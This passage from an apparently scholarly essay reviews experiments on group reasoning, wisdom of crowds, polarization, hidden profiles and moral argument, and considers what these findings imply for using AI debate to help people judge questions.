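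The share of groups that improved depends on the scoring. Karadzhov and colleagues gave partial credit for each card that a person rightly chose or left alone, and by that measure 64 per cent of groups did better after talking. Shao gave credit only for a fully correct selection, and by that measure 41 per cent of the groups in the smaller sample improved and 4 per cent got worse.

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) found that groups in these chats gained more when their members started with a greater variety of answers, whether or not one of those answers was right. Groups of three or more gained more than pairs, but group size made no further difference once the researchers controlled for the variety of answers. Longer conversations were only slightly more successful. These are correlations, so something else about the more varied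 groups may have helped them. But Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts the same pattern, because people who start with the same answer have little to argue about.

### A task on which groups did worse

Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentine students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically from its premises. Half the students worked alone and half in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. Groups were right about 81 per cent of the valid arguments, compared with 68 per cent for individuals. On invalid arguments, groups scored 70 per cent and individuals 74 per cent.

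The groups had most trouble with invalid arguments whose conclusions were easy to believe. Individuals were right about these 61 per cent of the time and groups about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. In one such argument, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If every writer were a famous woman and none were actresses, both premises could still be true and the conclusion would be false.

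The statistical test for this difference counted each group member as a separate case, even though all members of a group gave the same answer, so the result is less certain than it appears. In a second study, 115 students worked alone, then in groups, then alone again. Discussion improved their overall scores, but again it didn't help them with invalid arguments. Massolo and Traversi's later study, described above, found a similar pattern with arguments on factual topics.

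One sentence about the famous women who don't act is enough to show the flaw in the argument about writers. But somebody has to think of that example, and people who already accept a conclusion have little reason to look for a case in which it would be false. A debater assigned to attack the argument would have a reason to look for one.

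## When the right answer wins a discussion, and when it does not

The Argentine groups could have rejected the argument about famous women if one member had thought of the counterexample and the others had followed it. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out what a group needs before one member can show the rest that an answer is right:

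1. The members agree on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, for solving the problem.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Those who can't solve it know enough to recognise the right answer when somebody presents it.
4. Those who can solve it are able and willing to explain it, and have time to.

The problem about Julie's bookshelf, which Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds, illustrates each condition. The children all accept counting and addition, so they agree on a system. They also have enough information to work out that the shelf holds 76 books, because they know the favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. If they knew only its position from the left, the shelf could hold any number of books from 33 up. A child who answered 77 has to be able to see, once a classmate points it out, that adding 33 and 44 counts the favourite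 twice. A four-year-old probably couldn't see this. The classmate has to be able to explain it, and want to, before the lesson ends. A child who guessed 76 by luck fails this fourth condition because she can't explain why the answer is right.

A group can also meet the conditions partly. Its members can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without being able to show which answer is right. For example, scientists with several possible explanations can often show that one conflicts with the data, but if two others both fit, nobody can show which is right until more data come in.

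In an AI debate, the third condition depends on the judge and the fourth on the debaters. A more capable debater may be better at explaining, but this helps only if the judge knows enough to follow the explanation or can learn enough during the debate.

### Logic, facts and ethics at a science fair

The French science fair is useful here because Mercier and Claidière used the same procedure for different kinds of problems. Their 1,958 visitors took part in 33 groups of about 20 to more than 200 people. Each group worked on one of six problems, two logical or mathematical, two factual and two ethical. The visitors sat in a grid and first worked in silence, writing down five answers over about five minutes. They then talked with up to eight immediate neighbours and wrote down an answer every minute for ten minutes. The experimenters told them to aim for a consensus.

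The table gives the results for the four problems that have a correct answer. The baguette problem is the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a sweet.

| Problem | Individuals before discussion | Individuals after discussion | Group's majority or average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 12% right | 84% right | Wrong in every group before, right in every group after |
| Baguette and sweet | 41% right | 91% right | Right in two groups before, in every group after |
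| Lifts in the Empire State Building | Off by 55 on average | Off by 48 | Closer to the truth in all six groups |
| Goals in the 2010 World Cup | Off by 96 on average | Off by 52 | Closer in two groups, further away in two |

On the Paul and Linda problem, the share of members with the right answer rose from at most 17 per cent to at least 75 per cent in every group. Voting could not have achieved this. Burdea and Woon (2025) explain that a majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right as long as individual opinions are generally correct. Here they were generally wrong, so a larger group would have been more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

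The two factual problems fail the second condition, since nobody in the discussions had the records, but discussion still reduced people's errors. It affected the average guesses differently because people had started with different kinds of mistake. The building has 73 lifts and nearly everyone had guessed too low, so when discussion moved the guesses up, the average improved as well. Guesses about the World Cup fell on both sides of the right answer, 145, and discussion mostly moved the extreme ones closer to it. If two people guess 100 and 200, they are off by 45 and 55, but their average, 150, is off by only 5. If they talk and move to 140 and 160, their errors fall to 5 and 15, but their average is still 150.

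On the World Cup question, the visitors moved 36 goals closer to the right answer on average, but hardly any closer to their group's starting average, so they were doing more than averaging their answers with their neighbours'. Mercier and Claidière conclude that arguments led them towards the right answer. That is plausible, but the answer sheets don't record what people said to one another. Some visitors may have deferred to a neighbour who seemed to know about football.

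For the ethical problems, 499 visitors considered compensation for a lost finger and for worms in a meal. Mercier and Claidière report that discussion affected these answers no more than thinking alone did, as they had expected.

They were right to warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, partly because of how they scored the answers. One coder sorted them into types, such as a sum of money, a monthly allowance or the cost of medical treatment. The researchers set aside about a quarter of the answers, which fitted none of these types, and then tracked how many people gave the answer that had been most common before discussion. If "answer" here means a type of answer, as the description suggests, a visitor who went from 5,000 euros to 50,000 would count as not having changed her mind. The result is therefore weak evidence that moral discussion doesn't change people's views, and it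 doesn't show whether discussion improves them.

All 33 groups worked in silence before they talked, and no group stayed silent throughout, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra time. Extra time probably explains little of the improvement on the logic problems, because the silent classes in Lyon had improved so little. On the factual problems, the visitors' errors began to fall only once they could talk. The ethical problems have no such comparison, and visitors who had already written the same figure five times may have been reluctant to change it.

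Working alone first may also have improved the discussions. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, a study of people who made judgements in pairs, found that discussion greatly harmed accuracy when the partners had not first made their own estimates, because they considered a narrower range of answers. When they had made their own estimates first, discussion helped them catch very large errors. Someone who reads an AI debate before forming a view might have the same problem, although reading a debate is rather different from estimating with a partner. Writing down her own answer first would take little effort.

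### One minute to agree

Mercier and Claidière took their factual questions from an earlier experiment with an even larger crowd. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes that experiment. One of the researchers stood on stage at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and asked 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight alone again.

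People's own estimates were 31 per cent more accurate after the discussions. On the four questions that the groups had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3 per cent. The science fair lacked this kind of comparison. The comparison is imperfect because every group discussed the same four questions, which may have been easier to improve on than the others.

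A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses. But the average of just four groups' agreed answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses.

To see how this can happen, it helps to separate the error that all the groups share from the errors that differ between them. Let $b$ be the shared error and $v$ the variance of the groups' answers, which measures how widely they scatter. If the groups are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $m$ answers is

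$$b^2+\frac{v}{m}.$$

Suppose discussion reduces the error that groups share, $b$, from 10 to 5 but increases the scatter between groups, $v$, from 100 to 175. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ groups' answers is $b^2 + v/n$. For one group, this is 200 both before and after, so discussion seems to have achieved nothing. For four groups, it falls from 125 to about 69. Averaging more groups reduces the effect of scatter but not the shared error, which falls only if the answers themselves improve.

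These numbers are invented, but Navajas and colleagues found the same pattern. The groups' agreed answers had less shared error than the averages of their first guesses, but they also differed more from group to group. A single discussion may therefore make an error that others don't, even when discussion helps on the whole. Someone relying on AI debate could read several debates on the same question. But the errors would cancel out only if the debates went wrong in different ways, which is doubtful if the same model argues all of them.

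Navajas and colleagues also tried to find out how the groups used their minute of discussion. They tested seven simple rules for combining first guesses, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none was as accurate as the groups' actual answers. They then repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them how they had reached agreement. On average, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, following whoever sounded most confident between 6 and 7, and averaging their estimates 5 or less. People may like to think that they reasoned together, and following the confident speaker also scored quite high, but both the ratings and the accuracy comparison suggest that the groups did reason together.

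People can make a useful argument in one minute if the question can be divided into parts. For example, someone can estimate the total goals in a World Cup by multiplying the number of matches by the goals in a typical match. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea.

These experiments make it hard to maintain the strict form of the narrow view, which supports AI debate only on questions where someone can show that an answer is right. People improved on questions where nobody could show this. A defender might reply that people gained from the parts they could demonstrate, such as the multiplication. This weaker version is more plausible, and it would also allow AI debate a role in moral questions, because those have demonstrable parts too.

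### Groups that already agree

The experimenters in Buenos Aires grouped people by a number on their answer sheets, not by their opinions. People more often discuss moral questions with those who share their outlook, which can lead to group polarization.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They met in small groups with others from their own city and discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder groups were on the whole more liberal than before, even in the views they gave anonymously, and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative.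 Members of each group also disagreed less with one another.

According to the persuasive-arguments explanation, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, this happens because of the arguments that members bring to the discussion. Suppose three friends lean towards the treaty, and each knows two arguments for it and one against. The argument against is the same for all three, but the arguments for are all different. After they talk, each knows six arguments for the treaty and still only one against, so each supports it more strongly. Nobody has reasoned badly, and all seven arguments may be good, but the arguments known to friends who already agree are a poor sample of those that exist.

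A second explanation is that people want to seem at least as committed as those around them, so they adjust their positions when they learn where the others stand. Psychologists have found evidence for both explanations. The second would not apply to a person reading an AI debate alone, who has no group to impress, but the first still could, because the arguments she reads may be one-sided.

Sunstein, a legal scholar, takes polarization as a warning about deliberation in general. Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory predicts polarization in like-minded groups, and that such polarization doesn't count against argument between people who disagree. The reply is fair, but the Colorado groups began with some disagreement, and it tended to shrink rather than moderate the majority's views. A little disagreement is evidently not always enough to prevent polarization, and Mercier and Sperber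 don't say how much a group needs.

A group that moves towards an extreme hasn't necessarily moved away from the truth. Navajas and colleagues compare the way their groups spread apart to polarization, but those groups' answers became less biased as they spread. The experimenters could tell because they knew the correct answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In the Colorado experiment, discussion made people's views depend more on which city they lived in. That is worrying, but nobody had a correct answer to check against on questions such as civil unions, so the experiment can't show which city was further from the right answer.

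### What only one member knows

A group can also fail when its members have all the information they need between them but never combine it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The group as a whole meets the second condition, but no single member does.

Suppose four colleagues are choosing between two job applicants. Anna has eight strengths and Ben has four. Each colleague knows about all of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's, and each knows a different two. Each therefore arrives thinking that Ben is better, by four strengths to two. If they pooled what they know, they would see that Anna is better, by eight to four.

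In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student body president, one of whom had more good qualities than the others. When every member had the full descriptions, more than four groups in five chose that candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's good qualities, fewer than one group in four did, even though the members could have reconstructed the full descriptions by sharing what they knew.

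Simple probability explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance. The discussion therefore mostly covers what everybody already knew.

Myside bias makes this worse. A colleague who arrives in favour of Ben will look for reasons to hire Ben, and may not mention the two strengths of Anna's that only that colleague knows about. Mercier and Sperber's division of labour depends on someone arguing for each option, but in a hidden profile nobody starts out supporting the best one.

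AI debate would solve part of this problem. A debater arguing for Anna would have good reason to mention all eight of her strengths, if it knew about them. But a person asking a personal moral question often knows things that the debaters don't. The daughter deciding about the care home may remember how frightened her father was during a week in hospital. Neither AI system can use this unless she mentions it, and she may not realise it matters until one of them asks.

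### Sorting a question about meat

Moral questions mix parts that people can demonstrate to one another with parts that they can't. Suppose a man is deciding whether to give up pork from factory farms, and a friend offers him this argument:

1. Pigs on factory farms suffer severely.
2. If he stops buying the pork, fewer pigs will be raised this way.
3. He can stay healthy without it.
4. It is wrong to contribute to severe suffering for a minor benefit.
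5. What he would lose by giving up the pork is minor.
6. So he should give it up.

The first three premises are mainly factual and the next two mainly evaluative. Whether the conclusion follows from them is a question of logic. The table shows how far each part meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions.

| Part of the argument | Agreed system? | Enough information? | Can he follow it? | Can his friend show it? |
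|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs suffer severely | Mostly | About their conditions, yes; about their feelings, less | Yes | In part |
| Fewer pigs will be raised | Yes | Roughly | Yes | In part |
| He can stay healthy | Yes | Usually | With some help | With a doctor's help |
| Minor benefits don't justify severe suffering | Only if both accept similar principles | More facts may not help | He can understand it | Not to someone who rejects the principles |
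| His loss is minor | Only in part | He knows what he would miss | Yes | No |
| The conclusion follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second premise is uncertain, but one person can still demonstrate a lot about it to another. The man may object that a shop won't notice if he buys one packet fewer. His friend can ask him to suppose that the shop orders pork in cases of 20 packets. Most purchases make no difference to the order, but about one in 20 triggers another case. On average, each purchase adds $\frac{1}{20}\times 20=1$ packet to what the shop orders. The man can check this arithmetic himself, and it answers his objection.

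It doesn't show how many pigs would be spared. If fewer people buy pork, the price may fall and other people may buy more, so farms will probably cut production by less than the amount he gives up. To estimate how much less, he needs figures from economists, which he will have to take on trust because he can't check them at the dinner table, even though somebody else could check them elsewhere.

The first premise has a similar gap. Farm inspectors can count the sows that live in crates too narrow to turn round in, and the sows that have injuries, but nobody can directly measure what this is like for the pig. Scientists infer it from behaviour and physiology. Most people accept that pigs feel pain, but "severely" is harder to settle and is partly a value judgement.

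The friend can also use logic to put pressure on the man's values. He may think it wrong to keep a dog in a crate like that for the sake of a small saving. She can then point out that he can't consistently hold all three of these views:

- It is wrong to treat a dog this way for a minor benefit.
- It is not wrong to treat a pig this way for a minor benefit.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the dog and the pig.

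She has shown that he must give up at least one of them, but not which one. He could decide that he was wrong about pigs, that people owe more to animals they have taken in as companions, or even that he has been sentimental about dogs. He is in much the same position as the scientists who have ruled out one explanation and still have others that fit.

The fourth premise fails the first condition unless the man and his friend already accept similar principles. If they do, she may be able to show him that the conclusion follows, given the facts. But people who share moral principles often share moral conclusions too, and then they may not disagree enough to keep them from polarizing. Discussion works so well on the four cards because people agree about logic while disagreeing about which cards to turn over. People who disagree about eating meat often disagree about the principles too.

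An argument like this one is easier to refute than to establish, because the friend needs all five premises, while someone arguing against her needs to show only that one is false. If no fewer pigs would be raised whatever the man bought, the argument would fail even if he accepted all its moral premises. That still wouldn't show that it is acceptable for him to keep buying the pork. He might think it wrong to profit from cruelty even when his refusal would make no difference to the animals, and he couldn't learn from any figure about pork production whether he was right.

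## Whether argument changes and improves people's moral judgements

Suppose the man stops buying pork from factory farms after this conversation. His friend's argument may have persuaded him, or he may have stopped to keep the peace, or because he admires her and wants to live as she does. Even if the argument persuaded him, it may have moved him from a correct view to a mistaken one.

People may change a moral judgement through persuasion, because of the reasons they have heard, or through conformity, by moving towards other people's answers regardless of the reasons behind them. A researcher can't tell which happened from the changed answer alone, but can compare people who hear an argument with people who learn only what others think, and can ask for a private answer after the discussion. Neither method shows whether the new answer is better. *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief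 Formation*, a thesis, similarly argues that nobody can reasonably call people's beliefs biased without evidence that they depart systematically from a well-specified standard.

### Improvement without an answer key

Researchers can still assess some features of a person's moral view.

People can check whether a moral view is consistent, but a consistent view can still be mistaken. Suppose it is wrong to keep either a dog or a pig in a crate. A man who condemns crating dogs but accepts crating pigs could become consistent by accepting both, and he would then be wrong about both animals instead of one.

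People who argue about a moral question can also correct each other's mistakes about relevant facts, such as how factory farms keep pigs. But two people who know the same facts can still weigh them differently, and a clever person may use new information to make a better excuse.

Another test is whether a person's view lasts. If she still expresses it after a week's thought, a new objection and a differently worded question, she is more likely to really hold it than if she expressed it only while her friends were watching. But prejudices can pass this test too, and someone who changes her mind often may be responding well to good arguments.

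A researcher can also ask people to state the case against their own view in terms that their opponents would accept. This identifies people who have adopted a conclusion without knowing the objections to it. But someone can describe both sides fairly and still choose the worse one.

These standards sometimes conflict. A person who learns a surprising fact may be less consistent until she works out which of her other views it should change.

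### Reasons that come afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that intuition and emotion produce most moral judgements and that people then find reasons to justify them. Mercier and Sperber accept much of this in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). They describe an experiment in which people judged a moral story more harshly when the room smelled of fart spray. They also describe Israeli parole judges who granted about two-thirds of requests at the start of the day and almost none just before their snack break.

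The evidence for both findings is weaker than it once seemed. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled the experiments on disgust and found a small average effect, which disappeared when they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that the parole boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers just before the breaks, and such prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway.

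An experiment from the 1970s by Melvin Snyder and his colleagues is more convincing. Students who believed they were evaluating old comedies could sit at either of two televisions. Another supposed participant was already seated at each, and one of them wore heavy metal braces. When the televisions showed different films, the students consistently chose whichever film let them avoid the person with the disability. They were much less likely to avoid that person when both televisions showed the same film. Apparently, they had been using their taste in comedies as an excuse to sit elsewhere.

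Mercier and Sperber's historical example of such excuse-making is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and owned nearly two hundred slaves. He used one of the best minds of his time and a large library to argue that emancipation would end in a race war and that black people were inferior. But Mercier and Sperber also note how Snyder's students acted when they had no excuse. People don't seem able to justify everything they want to do, so having to give reasons can restrain them a little.

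Haidt and proponents of the argumentative theory disagree mainly about how listeners respond to moral arguments. Haidt thinks people wrongly expect that refuting an opponent's moral arguments will change the opponent's mind. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people whom Haidt and his colleagues interviewed said it was wrong and gave nine reasons on average. The interviewer answered each reason, for example by pointing out that there could be no child with birth defects, but most people kept their verdict.

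Mercier and Sperber reply that someone can rationally keep a view she can't defend. She may have a sound intuition that is hard to put into words. Or she may trust experts who could answer the argument even though she can't, as many people do about climate change. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) offered a simpler explanation, that many people don't believe the story's premise that no harm will follow.

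Mercier and Sperber's reply is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test. The theory predicts that people will change their minds after a strong moral argument, but it is also consistent with their not doing so, since they may be relying sensibly on an intuition. A proper test would require specifying in advance which moral beliefs should change in response to argument. Mercier and Sperber partly do this. They expect people to resist arguments about incest, or about anything that marks them as loyal to their community, and to be more open to arguments about what the police should do about local crime.

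Haidt also allows that one person can change another's judgement by giving reasons, so he is less pessimistic about conversation than his metaphor of a dog and its tail suggests. He thinks the reasons work by triggering new intuitions in the listener. Mercier, who answered Haidt in 2011, likewise thinks that arguments draw on the listener's intuitions. They differ mainly about how often reasons change people's judgements, which experiments could test.

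*The power of moral arguments* reports three studies by Mercier and colleagues, with mixed results. In one, arguments changed people's minds even on some emotionally charged moral judgements. In the other two, discussion had no consistent effect. This difference between arguments and discussion is awkward for Mercier's theory. One possible explanation is that experimenters can choose a strong argument, while people in a conversation may never come up with one.

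### Cases with an agreed verdict

Because moral questions have no answer key, Mercier and Sperber suggest using questions on which children disagree but adults don't. The psychologist Jean Piaget told children about two boys. John opens a door, not knowing there is a tray of cups behind it, and breaks six cups. David climbs on a chair to take sweets while his mother is out and breaks one cup. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen found that most nine-year-olds thought John was naughtier. When they paired children who disagreed, the pairs were five times more likely to end up blaming David than John.

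This is improvement by a stated standard, agreement with adults, which is sensible for broken cups. The question is also close to a demonstrable problem, because a child who sees that John couldn't have known about the tray can say so, and her partner can check this against the story. For most of history, though, nearly all adults would have told a child that slavery was acceptable, so a child who moved towards their view would have moved away from the truth.

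The British campaign against the slave trade is Mercier and Sperber's most ambitious example of argument changing moral judgements. Defenders of the trade claimed that Africans were better off as slaves, that slaves travelled in comfort and that abolition would ruin Liverpool. Few people in Britain could check these claims. The abolitionists argued that a nation proud of its liberty and its Christianity could not consistently trade in human beings. They also presented evidence about the trade, which Thomas Clarkson spent years travelling round England to gather, and former slaves and former slavers described what they had seen.

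William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, argued from his opponents' premises. The anti-abolitionists relied on Edward Long's *History of Jamaica*, which said that slaves had more children when their work was lighter. Wilberforce replied that if the owners were less brutal, the slave population would sustain itself and nobody would need the slave trade. In 1792 three-quarters of the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition. The House of Lords delayed, war with France made all radical causes suspect, and the trade became illegal only in 1807.

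The public debate improved British opinion, judged by consistency and correct facts, and the conclusion it reached has lasted. It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to argument. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that economic and political factors helped, and Parliament heard many of the same arguments in the years when it did nothing. Mercier and Sperber also chose the case knowing how it ended. Argument can also spread bad ideas. Jefferson's writing about race, which began as an excuse, later influenced the pseudoscience of American racial anthropology. An unbiased test would need a sample of major public arguments chosen without regard to who won.

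A smaller political example comes from Omagh, Northern Ireland, where a bomb killed 29 people in 1998. Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and two colleagues later brought together Catholics and Protestants from the area to discuss education policy, including religiously mixed schools. The participants did not polarize. They changed their minds on several points, knew much more about education policy afterwards, and found one another more trustworthy and open to reason than they had expected. The gain in knowledge meets the factual standard, but discussion may not have caused it, because organisers of these events, called deliberative polls, usually also give participants briefing papers and a chance to question experts.

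### Two minutes to agree

The research team that asked an audience in Buenos Aires about the height of the Eiffel Tower later used nearly the same procedure for moral questions. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 3,288 people at another event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a conference in Vancouver. Everyone first rated how acceptable some controversial actions were, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then discussed each action in groups of three for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a rating if it agreed on one, or an X if it didn't, and the researchers told participants that neither outcome had any advantage. In Buenos Aires, people then rated the actions again in private.

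The table shows the private ratings in Buenos Aires. The spread is the standard deviation, which is larger when people's ratings differ more.

| Action | Average before | Average after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the family | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
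| A couple end a pregnancy in the 20th week, where this is legal and safe | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Researchers delete an AI program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The first action is Haidt's story about Julie and Mark. The median rating for it rose from 0 to 2. Most people still disapproved, but a short conversation changed some people's judgements of the case Haidt used to show how little effect arguments have.

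Some ratings would have drifted without discussion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. Navajas and colleagues checked this with 98 students who rated the same actions twice and answered questions about city populations in between. Ratings below 5 rose by only 0.27 on average. Among people whose rating was the highest or lowest in their group of three, about 13 per cent changed their minds without discussion and about 46 per cent changed them with it. The difference is large, although the comparison isn't perfect because the students were younger than the audience.

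About 73 per cent of the final ratings came from people whose group had agreed. In those groups, the final rating of a member who started at one extreme depended partly on the starting rating of the member at the other extreme. Of the two starting ratings' combined influence, about a third came from the other member's and two-thirds from her own. In groups that failed to agree, the other member's starting rating had almost no influence. This difference may arise because agreeing changes people, or because people who are ready to change agree more easily.

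Whether a group agreed depended most on the member with the middle opinion. Groups agreed more often when that member was confident and when the members at the extremes were not. They also agreed more often when the middle opinion lay about halfway between the others, as with ratings of 0, 5 and 10. Navajas and colleagues conclude that a confident moderate acts as a mediator.

Following the person in the middle can make a group more extreme. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10 and all settle on the middle rating of 9, their average rises from 6.3 to 9. Overall, about 41 per cent of the discussions moved a group's average away from the midpoint of the scale, and about 43 per cent moved it towards the midpoint. The moves towards it were larger. The table also shows that the audience as a whole came no closer to agreement, since the spread of ratings grew for three of the four actions. Members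 of a group moved closer to one another, but different groups settled on different numbers.

People changed their private ratings, so they weren't only being polite. But nobody recorded what they said, and no one in the experiment learned the others' ratings without hearing their reasons. A person who moved from 0 to 4 may have heard a good argument, or may have thought that two reasonable strangers couldn't both be badly wrong. The new view also had to last only a few minutes to be counted. People became more confident even in groups that failed to agree, though finding that two others still disagree after hearing your reasons might be a reason to become less confident.

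### What a group decides and what its members think

In other experiments, people apparently did not keep the judgements they had reached as a group. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, used stories in which someone breaks a moral rule for a greater total benefit. Accepting such a choice is called a utilitarian judgement, after the theory that the right action is whichever has the best consequences overall. In one story, a German journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder. He keeps quiet, which saves a trade agreement and 10,000 jobs. In others, somebody kills one person to save several.

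Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 73 people in Munich worked in 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately rated 16 choices from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). The groups then discussed eight of the choices for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 again.

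The groups accepted the rule-breaking more readily than their members had in private, with about 45 per cent higher odds of giving a verdict above any given point on the scale. When the members answered privately again, they returned roughly to their original judgements. By one statistical measure, the data were about 16 times as likely if private opinion had stayed the same as if it had changed. The result was the same for the stories the groups had discussed and the ones they hadn't.

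Keshmirian had considered three ways a group might affect its members' verdicts. People might want to look principled in front of others, which would make their verdicts less utilitarian. They might reason better together, which would make their verdicts more utilitarian, and they would keep their new views. Or being in a group might make it less stressful to approve something unpleasant, in which case the shift towards utilitarian verdicts would fade once people were alone. The first experiment fitted the third prediction. It looks like a clear case of outward conformity, in which people consent to a group verdict without adopting it.

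The second experiment makes this less clear. Seventy people in 15 groups rated eight of the choices over video calls, first in private, then as a group, then in private again, and filled in a questionnaire about anxiety after each stage. The average ratings for the three stages were 3.87, 4.11 and 4.01. The group ratings were significantly higher than the first private ones. The final private ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the members may have kept part of the shift.

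The anxiety scores don't fit the explanation very well either. People were less anxious after the group stage than after the first private stage, as Keshmirian expected, but they were even less anxious after the final private stage. If low anxiety makes people more utilitarian, the final private ratings should have been the most utilitarian. Perhaps people became calmer as the stories became familiar.

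Later studies have produced conflicting findings about what groups do. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two studies in which people judged both choices in ten dilemmas, one that follows a rule and a utilitarian one that breaks it for a greater benefit. They rated how acceptable each choice was and how far morality required it. Groups tended to find both choices more acceptable and less strictly required, as if settling on something everyone could accept, and did not shift towards the utilitarian choice.

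This could explain the Munich result. In that study, the person in the story always chose the greater benefit, and participants rated only whether that choice was acceptable, so a group that had become more tolerant of everything would have looked more utilitarian. Germar also found that groups tended to move further towards their majority's opinion and that members' private judgements changed afterwards, which conflicts with Keshmirian's first experiment.

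*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* supports a different interpretation. It uses a statistical model to separate three reasons someone might approve of a harmful act that benefits more people than it harms: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, or being less reluctant to act at all. Groups differed from individuals only in caring more about consequences. If that is right, discussion changes what people attend to rather than merely making them more lenient.

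Even then, a more utilitarian verdict is an improvement only if utilitarianism is closer to the truth than the view it replaces. Keshmirian also reviews evidence that people with psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers to these dilemmas, probably because moral rules matter less to them. That would make even a utilitarian hesitate to call such a shift an improvement. Discussion also doesn't always favour the greatest total benefit. Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) found that when people discussed how to divide resources, their decisions shifted because they focused on whoever would be worst off.

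People sometimes change their moral judgements without hearing any argument. In an experiment by Kundu and Cummins (2013), which Keshmirian reviews, participants called actions more or less permissible depending on what the majority around them said. But on the puzzle about Paul and Linda, nobody switched to the right answer after learning that most people had chosen it. A person can check a logic puzzle herself, whereas on a moral question other people's opinions may be the best evidence she has, or the safest to follow. Studies disagree about whether such shifts last. Cornwell and colleagues (2019) found that people's private attitudes generally followed the majority's, while participants in experiments by Rom and Conway (2018) changed only what they said in public. A shift after moral discussion is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than a shift after discussion of a logic problem.

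### Meat and money

The volunteers in these experiments rated stories about other people. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, instead looked at what students bought for lunch. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article on the topic, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

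Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

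A student might answer a questionnaire with what she thinks her teacher wants to hear, but she has less reason to change what she eats for lunch to please the teacher. The result is more striking because Schwitzgebel had earlier found that professors of ethics behave no better than other philosophers in several respects, such as replying to students' emails. The result doesn't show which part of the class had the effect, since the students had read an argument, talked about it and may have watched a film.

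In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same researchers had 730 students read and discuss the article, and showed half of them a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with or without the film. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, while it stayed constant among students who had not taken part. The film may have increased the effect on purchases. The comparison students came from outside the classes, so this second result is weaker evidence of cause than the first, but the two agree well.

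Reading and discussing an argument therefore seems able to change both moral opinion and behaviour, even without disturbing pictures, though some of the students may have been following their classmates or teaching assistant. Whether their moral judgements improved depends on whether the argument against factory farming was sound, so people who find it weak will see these results as effective campaigning by philosophers rather than moral progress.

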